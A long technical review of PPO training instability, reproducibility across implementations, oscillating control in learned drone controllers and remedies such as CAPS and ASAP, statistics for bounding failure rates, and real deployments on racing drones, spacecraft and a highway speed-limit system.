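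A second detail, the scaling of pixel values, has a more obvious effect. Atari screens have pixel values from 0 to 255, and the official program divides them by 255 before passing them to the network. When the bloggers left out this division in informal tests, the KL divergence exploded at the first policy update. They think the network's starting weights were unsuited to such large inputs.

Scores differ even between OpenAI's own versions of PPO. On the Atari game Breakout, the score was 275 in the original paper, 114 in the benchmark of a 2018 revision, and 409 when the bloggers ran the final version.

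*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compared five popular PPO programs on 56 Atari games. Three exceeded human performance in half of their trials, and the other two in less than 15 percent. The researchers read the source code and traced the gaps mainly to inconsistencies between the programs. When they repeated a published comparison using a different DDPG program, two of the three outcomes they tested reversed. They also found 23 papers that had treated different programs for the same algorithm as interchangeable.

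Engstrom and colleagues found that implementation details explain most of PPO's advantage over TRPO. A comparison between two algorithms is therefore hard to interpret unless both run in the same code base and get equal tuning effort.

### How accurate are PPO's estimates?

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) examined the quantities that PPO and TRPO estimate during training. They used three simulated robots (Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper) and a standard batch of about 2,000 time steps.

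They first collected ten separate gradient estimates from the same policy and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They also compared the estimates with a nearly exact gradient, computed on Humanoid from ten million time steps. Estimates from 2,000 time steps agreed poorly with one another and with the nearly exact gradient. Agreement was worse on Humanoid than on the easier robots, and it declined as training went on. The similarity to the nearly exact gradient was sometimes zero or negative. Reliable estimates would have required several times as much data.

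The policies still improved. A small step with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the true gradient gains about a tenth as much as a step of the same length along the true gradient, and PPO makes hundreds of updates. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless consider the relation between gradient quality and learning poorly understood. Weak agreement between gradient estimates may help explain why seeds matter so much, because two runs that start from the same policy but draw different samples can move in almost unrelated directions from the first update.

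The critic was also inaccurate. It fitted its training targets well, but those targets contain its own earlier estimates, and its values on Walker2d differed from the policy's actual returns by about 50 percent. The researchers measured how much the critic reduced gradient noise by comparing it with no baseline and with a far more accurate value function fitted to five million time steps. At the usual batch size, the critic reduced the noise only slightly, and much less than the accurate value function did. But policies trained without a baseline earned little more than a tenth of the reward, so either even a slight reduction in noise is valuable or the critic helps in some other way.

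Ilyas and colleagues moved the policy's weights along the direction of an update and compared the surrogate objective with the true return, which they measured using a million time steps per point. The two rose and fell together early in training, but later a step that raised the surrogate objective often lowered the true return. With far more data, TRPO's surrogate objective matched the true return much better. Increasing PPO's surrogate objective still lowered the true return in many cases, so sampling noise cannot be the only cause.

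These measurements come from small batches. Robot training with thousands of parallel simulators can use hundreds of thousands of time steps per update, which should make the gradient estimates much more reliable. However, the mismatch in PPO's surrogate objective may persist, since more data did not remove it.

### Noisy neighborhoods

A policy with a high return can have nearly the same weights as one that fails. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) took 600 policies from PPO, TD3 and SAC runs. Starting from each policy, they made 1,000 alternative single updates, each with different data, and measured the return after every update. They removed all randomness from the simulation and the actions, so any difference in return came from the weights.

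Policies with the same average return after an update could differ greatly in how often an update sharply lowered their return. For some policies, up to about 10 percent of single updates cut the return to less than half its most common value. On the Hopper task, one policy ran with a fast, curved gait that often failed after an update. Another policy with a similar return moved upright, sometimes more slowly, and stayed reliable.

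A failing policy usually collected rewards at the same rate as its successful neighbor until it made one misstep. The two-legged walker then fell, and HalfCheetah got stuck in a position where it earned little. Small differences can grow because each action changes the next state. If a deviation of one part in a million grows by 5 percent per step, it reaches full size after about 280 steps, well within a 1,000-step episode. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* uses chaos theory, which describes this kind of growth, to explain why the return can be an irregular function of the weights.

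The training method seems to affect how fragile a policy is. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* compares PPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move toward the ones that raise the return. Policies trained with evolution strategies typically tolerated random weight changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did before losing the ability to do the task, depending on how the researchers defined that loss of ability.

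Rahn and colleagues also found that more robust policies can lie close to fragile ones in weight space. When they gradually blended the weights of two policies from the same run, the return rarely collapsed along the way, even if only one of the policies was fragile. It often collapsed when the policies came from different runs. They then modified TD3 to reject an update if the worst returns after further updates would be too low. Within 40 gradient steps, this made the policies less prone to failure than ordinary training did. The method takes a lot of computation because every proposed update needs many test runs.

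A deployed controller's weights no longer change, so this fragility does not affect it directly. Rahn and colleagues suspect that the same fragility also makes policies sensitive to small differences between simulation and reality, but their experiments changed only the weights. They advise against simply deploying the last policy of a run.

### Coupled settings and weak baselines

Several PPO settings affect how far the weights move on each batch of data. On robot tasks, for example, doubling the epochs and halving the minibatch size raises the number of gradient steps per batch from the original 320 to 1,280. If the learning rate also doubles, the weights could move up to eight times as far, although each change looks modest.

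In *Proximal Policy Optimization Suffices for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Bouftini and Benzaouia (2026) argue that this coupling is the root cause of PPO's instability and makes it hard to tune. They instead compare trajectories from the policy that collected the data with those from the policy being trained, and stop the update when a measure of the difference crosses a threshold. This leaves one main number to tune, and they found a rule for adjusting it to the number of trajectory batches.

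With this rule, PPO outperformed earlier policy gradient methods on the DM Control Suite, a standard set of simulated control tasks. Bouftini and Benzaouia conclude that many reported improvements over PPO came largely from poorly tuned PPO baselines. That conclusion depends on whether the rival methods were tuned comparably, but it fits the evidence that settings and code can determine which method performs better.

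In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for training with limits on unsafe behavior, changing one shared setting reversed which of two methods earned more reward on a pushing task. Raising the entropy coefficient from 0 to 0.02 increased the reward of one PPO variant from 4.7 to 70.1, while the reward of another method, FOCOPS, fell from 53.5 to 29.3. Each figure comes from only three seeds, but the gaps are large.

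In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found that the problem extends beyond PPO to algorithms that learn from fixed datasets. Tuning often changed the rankings of these algorithms, and none was best across all environments.

Better tuning will not make PPO succeed on every task. In *PPO vs. SAC* (2026), PPO failed to learn to coordinate the two arms of a simulated space robot. In single-seed checks, the researchers changed the discount factor and the reward, and extended training from 4 million to 50 million steps, but the best configuration succeeded only 1 percent of the time. They attribute the failure to PPO discarding its rare successes after a few epochs, while SAC can reuse them from its replay buffer.

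### Choosing a policy to deploy

If an engineer trains ten policies and deploys the one with the highest test score, that score will tend to overstate the policy's true average return. Suppose all ten have a true average return of 3,000, and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 200. The highest score will average about 3,310, even though no policy is better than the others. If the policies do differ, picking the highest scorer is sensible, but its score will still tend to be too high. Scoring the chosen policy on a fresh set of trials removes this bias.

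An algorithm's best run also doesn't show how well it usually performs. Henderson and colleagues criticize papers that report only the top few of several runs, because someone else training with the same settings will usually get an ordinary run.

Average return can hide rare failures. Suppose one drone policy scores 60 on every flight, and another scores 62 on 99 percent of flights but crashes and scores 0 on the rest. The second has the higher average, 61.4, but a test of ten flights would miss its crashes about 90 percent of the time. A steady return can also mislead. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, Henderson and colleagues found that a policy could earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, so they recommend watching what a policy does.

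To bound a failure rate, an engineer can count trials without a failure. If each trial fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or more with 95 percent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
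|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 |

Andrychowicz and colleagues scored their policies over 100 episodes. If none of 100 episodes ends in failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a 1 percent failure rate at the same confidence takes 299 episodes with no failures, or 473 if one failure is allowed.

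Testing many candidates weakens the guarantee. Suppose ten policies each fail 1 percent of the time, and the engineer will deploy any that passes all 299 trials. Each has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40 percent. Keeping that chance below 5 percent takes 528 trials per policy. The engineer can instead choose a policy first and then run the 299 trials only on that one.

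The same formula applies to whole training runs. If all five runs succeed, the method's failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 10 percent takes 29 runs without a failure, far more than most papers report.

These figures apply to actual use only if the trials resemble it. If a drone completes 299 simulated flights without a crash, the 1 percent bound holds only for the winds, payloads and sensor errors that the simulator generates.

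## How does unstable training lead to an erratic controller?

If a drone's weights are frozen, unstable training can affect it only through the network that the engineer loads. Training runs with similar rewards can produce controllers that fly very differently. Some shake the motors, or lose control in situations that were rare in training. Which kind the engineer gets depends partly on chance, but also on the reward, the simulator and the control frequency. Few experiments separate the effects of these factors from those of the optimizer.

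### Similar rewards, different behavior

In *Neuroflight*, Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros (2019) trained a small network with PPO in simulation and used it to replace the PID controller on a racing drone. A pilot flew it through rolls, flips and dives, but in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore and colleagues from the same research group write that only one of dozens of the project's networks could control the real drone, despite good performance in simulation. In a later paper, they give the number as "a handful".

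Changing the random seed used in training can leave the return almost unchanged but still change how the controller moves. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore and colleagues trained eleven TD3 policies to hold a simulated pendulum upright. The standard deviation was 6 percent of the mean for the returns and 70 percent of the mean for the roughness of the motor commands. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls such differences between runs a major challenge for real-world use, where even one run can take a very long time.

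Average reward can also hide a complete failure to control the machine. In *Anchored Learning for On-the-Fly Adaptation*, El Mabsout, Mysore and colleagues (2023) trained drone controllers with four algorithms, which earned nearly equal average rewards (0.36 for PPO, 0.37 for TD3, 0.38 for DDPG and 0.40 for SAC). But the PPO networks set all the motors to full power and left them there, which does not steer the drone. They still earned some reward because most of the rotation rates requested in training were small. The DDPG networks kept adjusting the motors to follow the commands.

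Even a reward that includes smoothness may barely register a violent oscillation. The drone reward described at the start is the geometric mean of scores for tracking, smoothness and motor power. Suppose a controller tracks perfectly but switches every motor between 29 and 39 percent power at each step. Its smoothness score is 0.9 and its power score is 0.95, so its reward is

$$(1 \times 0.9 \times 0.95)^{1/3} \approx 0.95$$

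At 730 decisions per second, the motor commands would go up and down 365 times a second, which would reduce the reward by 5 percent. A perfectly smooth controller with a tracking error of about 43 degrees per second would earn the same reward.

Many benchmarks do not score smoothness. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) ran TRPO and PPO on a real industrial arm with a reward that depends only on the distance from the arm to its target. Such a reward penalizes jitter only when it moves the arm away from the target.

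### Action oscillation

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Action Oscillations through Learning Policy Inertia*, define action oscillation as choosing different actions in consecutive steps although the states differ only slightly. They blame its neglect on the habit of judging policies by total reward. For policies that choose from a list of actions, they measure the fraction of steps on which the action changes:

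$$\xi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}(a_t \neq a_{t-1})\right]$$

One measure of erratic control is the fraction of steps on which a policy changes its action. This ratio is 1 for a policy that alternates between two actions and 0.1 for one that changes its action every tenth step. Examples of erratic control include a Pong player that shakes its paddle for no reason and a simulated car that keeps switching between lane changes and speed changes.

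Motor commands almost always change a little, so this ratio would be useless for a drone. Mysore and colleagues instead split the command signal into its frequencies and compute

$$Sm = \frac{2}{n f_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i f_i$$

where $M_i$ is the strength of the signal at frequency $f_i$, $n$ is the number of frequencies and $f_s$ is the number of commands per second. Large, rapid swings raise the score, so a lower score means smoother control. Scores from different tasks are not comparable.

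On a real drone, oscillation can destroy the motors. Koch and colleagues explain that rapid changes in motor speed draw excessive current through the windings. The heat can break down the wire insulation, and the motor then short-circuits and burns out. They found that a reward based only on tracking error produces a network that behaves like an over-tuned PID controller, constantly correcting itself.

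To see whether complicated physics was necessary for such behavior, Mysore and colleagues built a one-dimensional problem with no noise. The controller observes the distance from its position $c_t$ to a goal $g_t$, and its action is added to the position:

$$s_t = g_t - c_t, \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + a_t$$

The ideal action is $a_t = s_t$, which reaches the goal in one step. The trained policies instead came close to on-off control, pushing hard one way or the other depending on which side of the goal they were on. If each push has size 0.1, a controller that starts 0.05 below the goal lands 0.05 above it, then moves back, and repeats this forever. Its error stays small, but its command reverses completely at every step.

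The researchers plot this result for TD3 and report similar responses from the other algorithms they tested. They suspect that oscillation is a local optimum that the policies learn early in training and fail to leave. This problem has no gap between simulator and machine, so such a gap cannot be the only cause of oscillation.

### Penalizing sharp changes

Their remedy is Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, or CAPS, which subtracts two penalties from the training objective:

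$$J^{\text{CAPS}} = J - \lambda_T \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert - \lambda_S \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t) \rVert$$

The temporal penalty discourages large changes in action from one step to the next. The spatial penalty discourages strong reactions to sensor noise by comparing the action in $s_t$ with the action in $\bar{s}_t$, a copy of the state with small random errors added. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of each penalty. Unlike a smoothness reward, the penalties act directly on the network, so the critic does not have to learn their effect first.

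Mysore and colleagues kept Neuroflight's PPO algorithm and network design but replaced its complicated reward with one for tracking and a minimum level of thrust. They trained ten CAPS controllers with different seeds, and all ten flew. For comparison, they also trained versions with only one of the penalties:

| Controller | Error in flight (degrees per second) | Current in flight (amps) | Roughness in simulation | Roughness in flight |
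|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Best Neuroflight network | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| PPO, temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| PPO, both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

The roughness figures are $Sm$ multiplied by 1,000. With both penalties, the drone used 79 percent less current than with the Neuroflight network and 40 percent less than with the PID controller. Its tracking error was almost twice as large as with either of them, though the researchers considered it acceptable for flight. The exact saving over Neuroflight is uncertain because the team measured Neuroflight's current in a hover test. They had to limit its flights because the motors overheated.

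The Neuroflight network was about 11 times as rough as the PID controller both in simulation and in flight, so most of its oscillation arose before the network was used on the real drone. Controllers trained with the temporal penalty alone were about 20 times as rough in flight as in simulation, so the simulator gap mattered a great deal for them. Adding the spatial penalty greatly reduced that increase, which is consistent with the network reacting to unfamiliar noise or motor behavior.

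A simulation test isolated the effect of CAPS by using the same tracking reward with and without its penalties. PPO tracked about equally well in both cases, but the penalties removed most of the oscillation and kept peak motor use below 20 percent. The flight comparison with Neuroflight does not isolate this effect, because the reward changed too.

### Why a filter can make things worse

Engineers often smooth a noisy control signal with a filter, but a network trained without one may perform poorly if one is added later. Mysore and colleagues added several filters to a trained network in the one-dimensional problem. A median filter and a moving average caused some overshoot and oscillation. A finite impulse response filter, which outputs a weighted sum of recent commands, caused a complete loss of control. They did not report such a loss on the drone.

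Delay alone can produce this failure. Suppose the network has learned the ideal action, $a_t = s_t$, and a filter delays each action by one step. With a fixed goal, the error then follows

$$s_{t+1} = s_t - s_{t-1}$$

An initial error of 1 becomes 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and so on, without settling. With a delay of two steps, the swings grow by about 15 percent per step. The original controller was perfect for the system it trained on, so even a well-trained network can fail this way.

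Training with the filter in place is also complicated, because the filter's output depends on past commands and the state has to include them. Preliminary tests without those commands in the state failed completely. Including them worked on some simple tasks, but not on the drone.

### Smoothing with ASAP

CAPS has to guess which states count as similar. A random error in a robot's joint angles may produce a posture the robot would never reach, and smoothing the policy there can reduce performance for no benefit. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, propose a method called ASAP, which treats states as similar if they could have followed the same previous state. A second output of the policy network, $\pi_P$, predicts the next action from the previous state, and the spatial penalty is

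$$L_S = \lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi_P(s_{t-1}) \rVert^2$$

This pulls the action toward what the network would typically do after $s_{t-1}$. ASAP also uses a temporal penalty from an earlier method, Grad-CAPS, based on $a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1}$. Commands of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 incur no temporal penalty because they rise steadily, but commands of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 are penalized because they reverse direction. The policy can therefore make large movements if it makes them steadily.

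On six simulated tasks, ASAP reduced roughness by an average of 43.3 percent with PPO and 27.9 percent with SAC. The largest reductions with PPO were 89.5 percent on Hopper and 80.4 percent on Walker. Return fell from 2,902 to 2,691 on Hopper and rose from 2,654 to 3,128 on Walker, so smoothing doesn't always lower return.

In a more realistic simulator, ASAP reduced a robot arm's average distance from its target from 0.90 to 0.62 centimeters. When the arm had to lift a cube, roughness fell by 60 percent and the average return hardly changed, but the standard deviation of the returns doubled. Kwak and Hwang think the penalty restricted exploration, so the controller did not learn the task properly with some random seeds. A penalty that makes the controller smoother can therefore make training less consistent. These results come from simulation, so they do not show whether ASAP reduces wear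 or current on a real machine.

### States and physics the policy never met

Neuroflight's training commands jumped from zero to a random rotation rate, stayed there for a few seconds and returned to zero, whereas a human pilot changes the commands continuously. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore and colleagues designed the RE+AL training framework to use random commands that varied smoothly, with both gentle and aggressive periods. Even with this training, large yaw commands sometimes caused a sudden roll or pitch. The pilot recovered easily, and such a glitch would not show up in an average tracking error.

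The simulated machine may also differ from the real one. In 2019, Koch and colleagues trained their network on a modified model of a 1,282-gram drone, but their real drone weighed 432 grams. When they replayed a flight's commands in simulation, the average tracking errors ranged from 1.5 to 4.1 degrees per second, depending on the axis. In the real flight, they ranged from 11.3 to 21.1, though gusts above 30 miles per hour also contributed.

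Koch later built a more accurate model, and Mysore and colleagues measured how much it still differed from real flight. They took 160 half-second segments of real flights and replayed the recorded motor commands in the simulator. After 0.003 seconds, or about two control steps, the simulated and real rotation rates differed by 3.05 degrees per second on average, and the difference kept growing. They argue that the simulator only has to be accurate over those two steps, because the controller then receives new measurements. When they gave the same controller the same pilot commands in simulation and in real flight, the average difference was 6.48 degrees per second, with spikes during aggressive maneuvers.

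However, accuracy over a few steps does not guarantee similar closed-loop behavior. *Reticulating Splines*, a lecture post on simulation-based control, warns that two nearly identical systems can perform completely differently once a controller closes the loop. In the delay example, a one-step delay only shifts the response by one step without feedback, but with feedback it turns a perfect controller into one that never settles. Real motors also need time to change speed, and *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* attributes a gap between simulated and real flight to inaccurate estimates of that time.

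### Is the optimizer to blame?

If unrestrained updates were the main cause of oscillation, PPO would usually produce smoother controllers than methods that do not limit their updates. Some evidence fits this. In the benchmarks by Mysore and colleagues, with eleven policies per algorithm, PPO's roughness on Lunar Lander was 11.4, compared with 34.9 for DDPG and 37.9 for TD3. PPO was also about five times smoother than both on the pendulum task, but its return was far worse (−669 compared with about −150), so it may have been smoother partly because it had not learned the task. SAC, which does not use PPO's clipping, was about as smooth as PPO on that task and got a good return.

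Mysore and colleagues suggest that random policies such as PPO's and SAC's become smoother because they explore more widely. Chen and colleagues expect them to become rougher, since rewarding randomness encourages varied actions. Kwak and Hwang's results do not clearly support either view. Without smoothing penalties, their PPO policies were about twice as rough as their SAC policies on Hopper and Walker but somewhat smoother on three other tasks.

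The reward seems to matter more than the algorithm, at least for this drone. RE+AL kept PPO and the improved Neuroflight simulator but changed the reward, the state and the training commands. Every RE+AL controller flew, with an average error of 4.20 degrees per second and a current of 5.86 amps. PPO therefore does not always produce rough controllers, and fixing them did not require a better simulator.

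Training also became more stable. Neuroflight's performance had dropped suddenly halfway through training, while RE+AL's stayed fairly steady after it leveled off. This is consistent with unstable training causing bad controllers, but the new reward could have improved training and the controller independently. Mysore and colleagues tested part of the reward design separately by comparing policies trained with multiplied reward components to policies trained with added ones on four simulated tasks. Multiplying reduced the variation between policies in 19 of 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the reward affects how consistent training is, but it doesn't show whether greater consistency improves flight.

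In one case, stable training went along with worse control. As RE+AL controllers trained for longer, they kept improving in simulation, but their motor commands on the real drone became noisier. The researchers suspect overfitting to the simulator. They call the increase in noise a preliminary finding because their data were incomplete.

Control frequency may also contribute. Mysore and colleagues found that networks seem more prone to rough control when they issue commands much faster than the machine can respond. The tasks they compared also differed in other ways, so control frequency is a plausible cause, but its effect was not measured separately. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) lists the time between actions and computation delays among the factors that simulation studies rarely examine.

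A comparison of two PPO programs comes closer to isolating the effect of the training algorithm. El Mabsout and colleagues found that a controller trained with OpenAI's older program learned to track the drone's commands, although with rough motor signals, while one trained with a newer program learned to hold the motors at full power. The network design was the same, and they searched widely for better settings. The training code can therefore change a controller's behavior, but this comparison does not show that oversized updates were the cause. In their search, higher policy learning rates tended to give the newer program higher rewards, which suggests that its updates were often too small.

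*Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) offers some support for limiting updates. Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues describe their algorithm as conservative but stable, and found it more suitable for a quadrotor than existing algorithms. Their network could steady a real drone thrown upside down at 5 meters per second. But they also used a different exploration strategy and a conventional controller to assist training, so the success cannot be credited to conservative updates alone.

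A direct test would vary only the limit on updates, keep the reward, simulator and control frequency fixed, and fly every resulting controller. None of these studies did this. They show that training can produce controllers with similar rewards and very different behavior, but not how much of that difference comes from unstable updates.

### Learning on the machine itself

If a robot's weights are not frozen, a bad update affects the robot immediately, and exploration is risky even without a bad update. *ROBEL* (2019), a set of low-cost robots for reinforcement learning research, warns that aggressive exploration can cause wear and permanent damage through collisions. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (2018) found that settings tuned for one robot often work on another, which can reduce the number of risky trials. Mysore and colleagues cite the same benchmark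 for overheating and hardware failure.

El Mabsout and colleagues studied learning in flight with a variant of DDPG. The drone sent its observations to a computer on the ground, which updated the network and sent it back by radio. The drone then switched to the new network without landing. For safety, the first tests used a light tether.

The controller had trained well in simulation. During the tethered tests, the researchers usually requested rotation rates below 50 degrees per second and occasionally more than 100. As the network adapted to the small commands, it became unable to follow the large ones. After a large command, the tracking error could grow exponentially while motor power rose sharply. The drone sometimes regained control but often lost it again.

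The researchers explain how gentle flight can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose the reward is $w_p R_p + w_d R_d$, where $R_p$ is high when the motors use little power and $R_d$ is high when the drone is near its target. If nearly all the data come from steady hovering, $R_d$ is always close to 1, and the action value is approximately

$$Q(s,a) \approx w_p Q_p(s,a) + \frac{w_d}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term is the same for every action, so the actions differ only in power use, and switching the motors off appears to be the best policy. A real drone would stop hovering as soon as it tried this, but the update would already have changed the controller by then.

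Their remedy, anchor critics, keeps the critic trained in simulation and adds one trained on real flight. The network maximizes the product of the two critics' normalized estimates, with an exponent that sets the weight of the simulation critic. If the network forgets how to handle the simulated maneuvers, the product falls. After 15 updates in free flight, the method had reduced the average current from 13.7 to 7.24 amps without a loss of control, though tracking error rose slightly, from 12.55 to 14.13 degrees per second.

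These tests show that an update can directly cause a loss of control, but they did not use PPO, and the researchers attribute the problem more to narrow data than to the size of the updates. PPO's clip would offer limited protection against this kind of forgetting, because a batch of data from gentle flight contains few or no large commands for the clip to act on.

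## What is known about such controllers in real use?

Teams have used controllers trained with PPO or a variant of it to fly racing drones, move a robot inside the International Space Station, turn a satellite and set speed limits on an American highway. All the training took place in simulation, including the further training that some teams did after a first test on the real machine. The published records include crashes, a failed docking and many overridden decisions, but none of the reports traces a failure on the machine to unstable training. Most of the records are short, and almost all come from the teams that built the systems.

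### Racing drones

Swift is an autonomous drone that races human pilots through a course of seven square gates. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) trained its policy with PPO in 50 minutes on one workstation, as described in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. The network chooses a total thrust and three rotation rates, the same commands a human pilot gives. A conventional PID controller turns these into motor commands, and a separate vision system estimates where the drone is.

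Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions. It lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. The policy cannot avoid the opponent because it receives no information about them. Kaufmann and colleagues do not say whether perception or control caused the gate collisions. They warn that the vision system can fail if the track looks different from its training images, for example in different light.

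Before the races, the team recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured the errors in the simulator's physics and in the drone's position estimates, and continued training with those errors included in the simulation. In simulated tests with realistic physics or sensor noise, a policy trained without this step could not finish a single lap, and neither could a policy trained on randomly varied physics or a conventional controller following a precomputed path. A controller can therefore fail because the simulator differs from the real machine, even if its training was stable.

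MonoRace, a more recent racing drone, uses a PPO-trained network with three layers of 64 neurons to send commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, without a PID controller. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) report in *MonoRace* that the drone won an independently organized competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating the other AI teams and three human world champions. The official results don't list a finishing time for the drone or the human pilot in the final.

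The team prepared six networks, and the faster ones were generally less reliable. The most reliable one succeeded in 38 of 43 flights (88.4 percent). Bahnam and colleagues attribute most of the five failures to development work or hardware. With so few flights, the network's true failure rate could be from about 5 to 25 percent, even if the flights were independent and equally difficult.

All six networks succeeded in roughly 90 percent of simulated flights. The simulator predicted lap times well but crash rates less well, because it did not accurately model the errors in position estimates that caused some of the real crashes.

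### Spacecraft

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 centimeters wide, that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. On May 27, 2025, a PPO-trained network controlled its motion through eight maneuvers over about seven minutes, as Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*. The network set the force and torque on the robot, and existing software translated them into fan commands.

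The first docking attempt failed. When the position error passed a preset threshold, the software switched to Astrobee's standard controller, which held the robot still. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause from the data, but they suspect an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. They also found that the network was less accurate than the standard controller, although the network's other maneuvers stayed within the permitted error.

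*Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025) compares three networks that the team had trained. One was trained on random targets from the start and reached its goal in fewer than 10 percent of simulated tests. The other two were trained on an easy maneuver first and then on harder ones, and they succeeded in 89 to 95 percent of tests. The team flew one of these two. That network's results varied by less than one percentage point across ten seeds, but the seeds changed only the test conditions, so the small spread does not show that PPO training is consistent.

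InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, turns using three reaction wheels. When a motor speeds up a wheel in one direction, the satellite rotates in the other. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a network with a variant of PPO to command the wheels once per second. They used a clip range of 0.2 and stopped an update early if the KL divergence reached 0.2, which is 20 times the limit in TRPO's original experiments. Training still produced a working controller with this loose limit.

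In its first test, on October 30, 2025, the network turned the satellite to its target in 114 seconds and held it within 1 degree of that target. But the team had trained it without a limit on rotation speed, and the satellite's safety rules shut the controller down above 20 degrees per second. The team therefore trained it further, with penalties for fast rotation and for abrupt changes in its commands.

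In December, the new network performed six different maneuvers and, two days later, one maneuver seven times. It settled to within 1 degree every time, while the satellite's standard controller did so in two of the six and three of the seven. This is weak evidence that learned control is better, because engineers had tuned the standard controller for a mission whose strictest requirement was 17 degrees. The satellite measured its rotation with gyroscopes alone, so the results also do not measure how accurately it pointed relative to the stars.

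The reaction wheels had faults that the simulator did not include. They could take up to 20 seconds to respond after being switched on, and at low speeds they sometimes failed to respond to commands. In orbit, the seven repeated maneuvers took 44 to 96 seconds to settle, compared with 14 to 38 seconds in simulation. The network reached its target once the wheels responded again. It gave more aggressive commands than the standard controller, though Djebko and colleagues did not consider this a problem in these tests.

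### Highway speed limits

The longest record comes from Interstate 24 near Nashville, where a learned policy sets the limits on 67 electronic signs along 17 miles of road. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues trained it with MAPPO, a version of PPO for several cooperating controllers, partly because MAPPO's training is stable (*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, 2025). All the signs use the same policy, which selects a limit between 30 and 70 miles per hour for each sign every 30 seconds. The system started on March 8, 2024, and made about 35 million decisions in its first six months.

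Fixed rules restrict these decisions. One rule removes options that would make the limit drop by more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. Others keep the posted limits close to the actual traffic speed, enforce local maximums, and lower the limit on any single sign that would otherwise show a higher one than the signs before and after it.

*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the first weeks, measured how often the later rules replaced the policy's choice. Over the whole day, the choice stood 98.4 percent of the time on westbound signs, excluding signs with a lower local maximum, and 81.3 percent with those signs included. In the eastbound afternoon rush, it stood only 86.6 percent of the time, even with such signs excluded. The true share of unaltered choices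 may be lower, because the researchers count a choice as the policy's own even if the first rule had already removed the option the policy would otherwise have chosen.

The policy's decision can be overridden even when it is not a mistake, because the traffic authority wants limits that drivers can easily understand, even if this rules out unusual patterns that might smooth traffic better. A low override rate therefore does not prove that the decisions were good.

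Preliminary figures show a 26 percent fall in the crash rate and a 50 percent fall in secondary crashes, which are those caused by an earlier crash. The figures compare different years, so other changes on the road may have contributed. They also do not separate the effect of the learned policy from the effect of having variable speed limits at all. A comparison with the road's previous control algorithm gives more direct evidence. The learned policy improved the accuracy of warnings about slow traffic by 14 percent and cut the delay in responding to unexpected congestion by 75 percent.

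### What went wrong

Sorting the recorded problems by cause gives the following picture:

| Cause | Recorded cases |
|---|---|
| Sensing or perception | Some MonoRace crashes; suspected in Astrobee's failed docking |
| Conditions outside training | Swift's four collisions with opponents |
| Hardware | InnoCube's unresponsive wheels; some MonoRace mishaps |
| Erratic action | Aggressive wheel commands on InnoCube, with no reported harm |
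| Faulty training | An Astrobee network that failed over 90 percent of simulated tests and never flew |
| Not determined | Swift's four gate collisions |

The Astrobee network that never flew is the only clear training failure among these cases. Stewart and colleagues improved on it by changing the order of the practice tasks, and they do not suggest that oversized updates caused the failure.

A training problem would be hard to recognize from these records. A team would need to fly several networks that differed only in their random seed, then check whether some failed more often. Astrobee flew only one network. MonoRace's six networks differed in their rewards and simulated physics, so their flight results do not isolate the effect of the seed.

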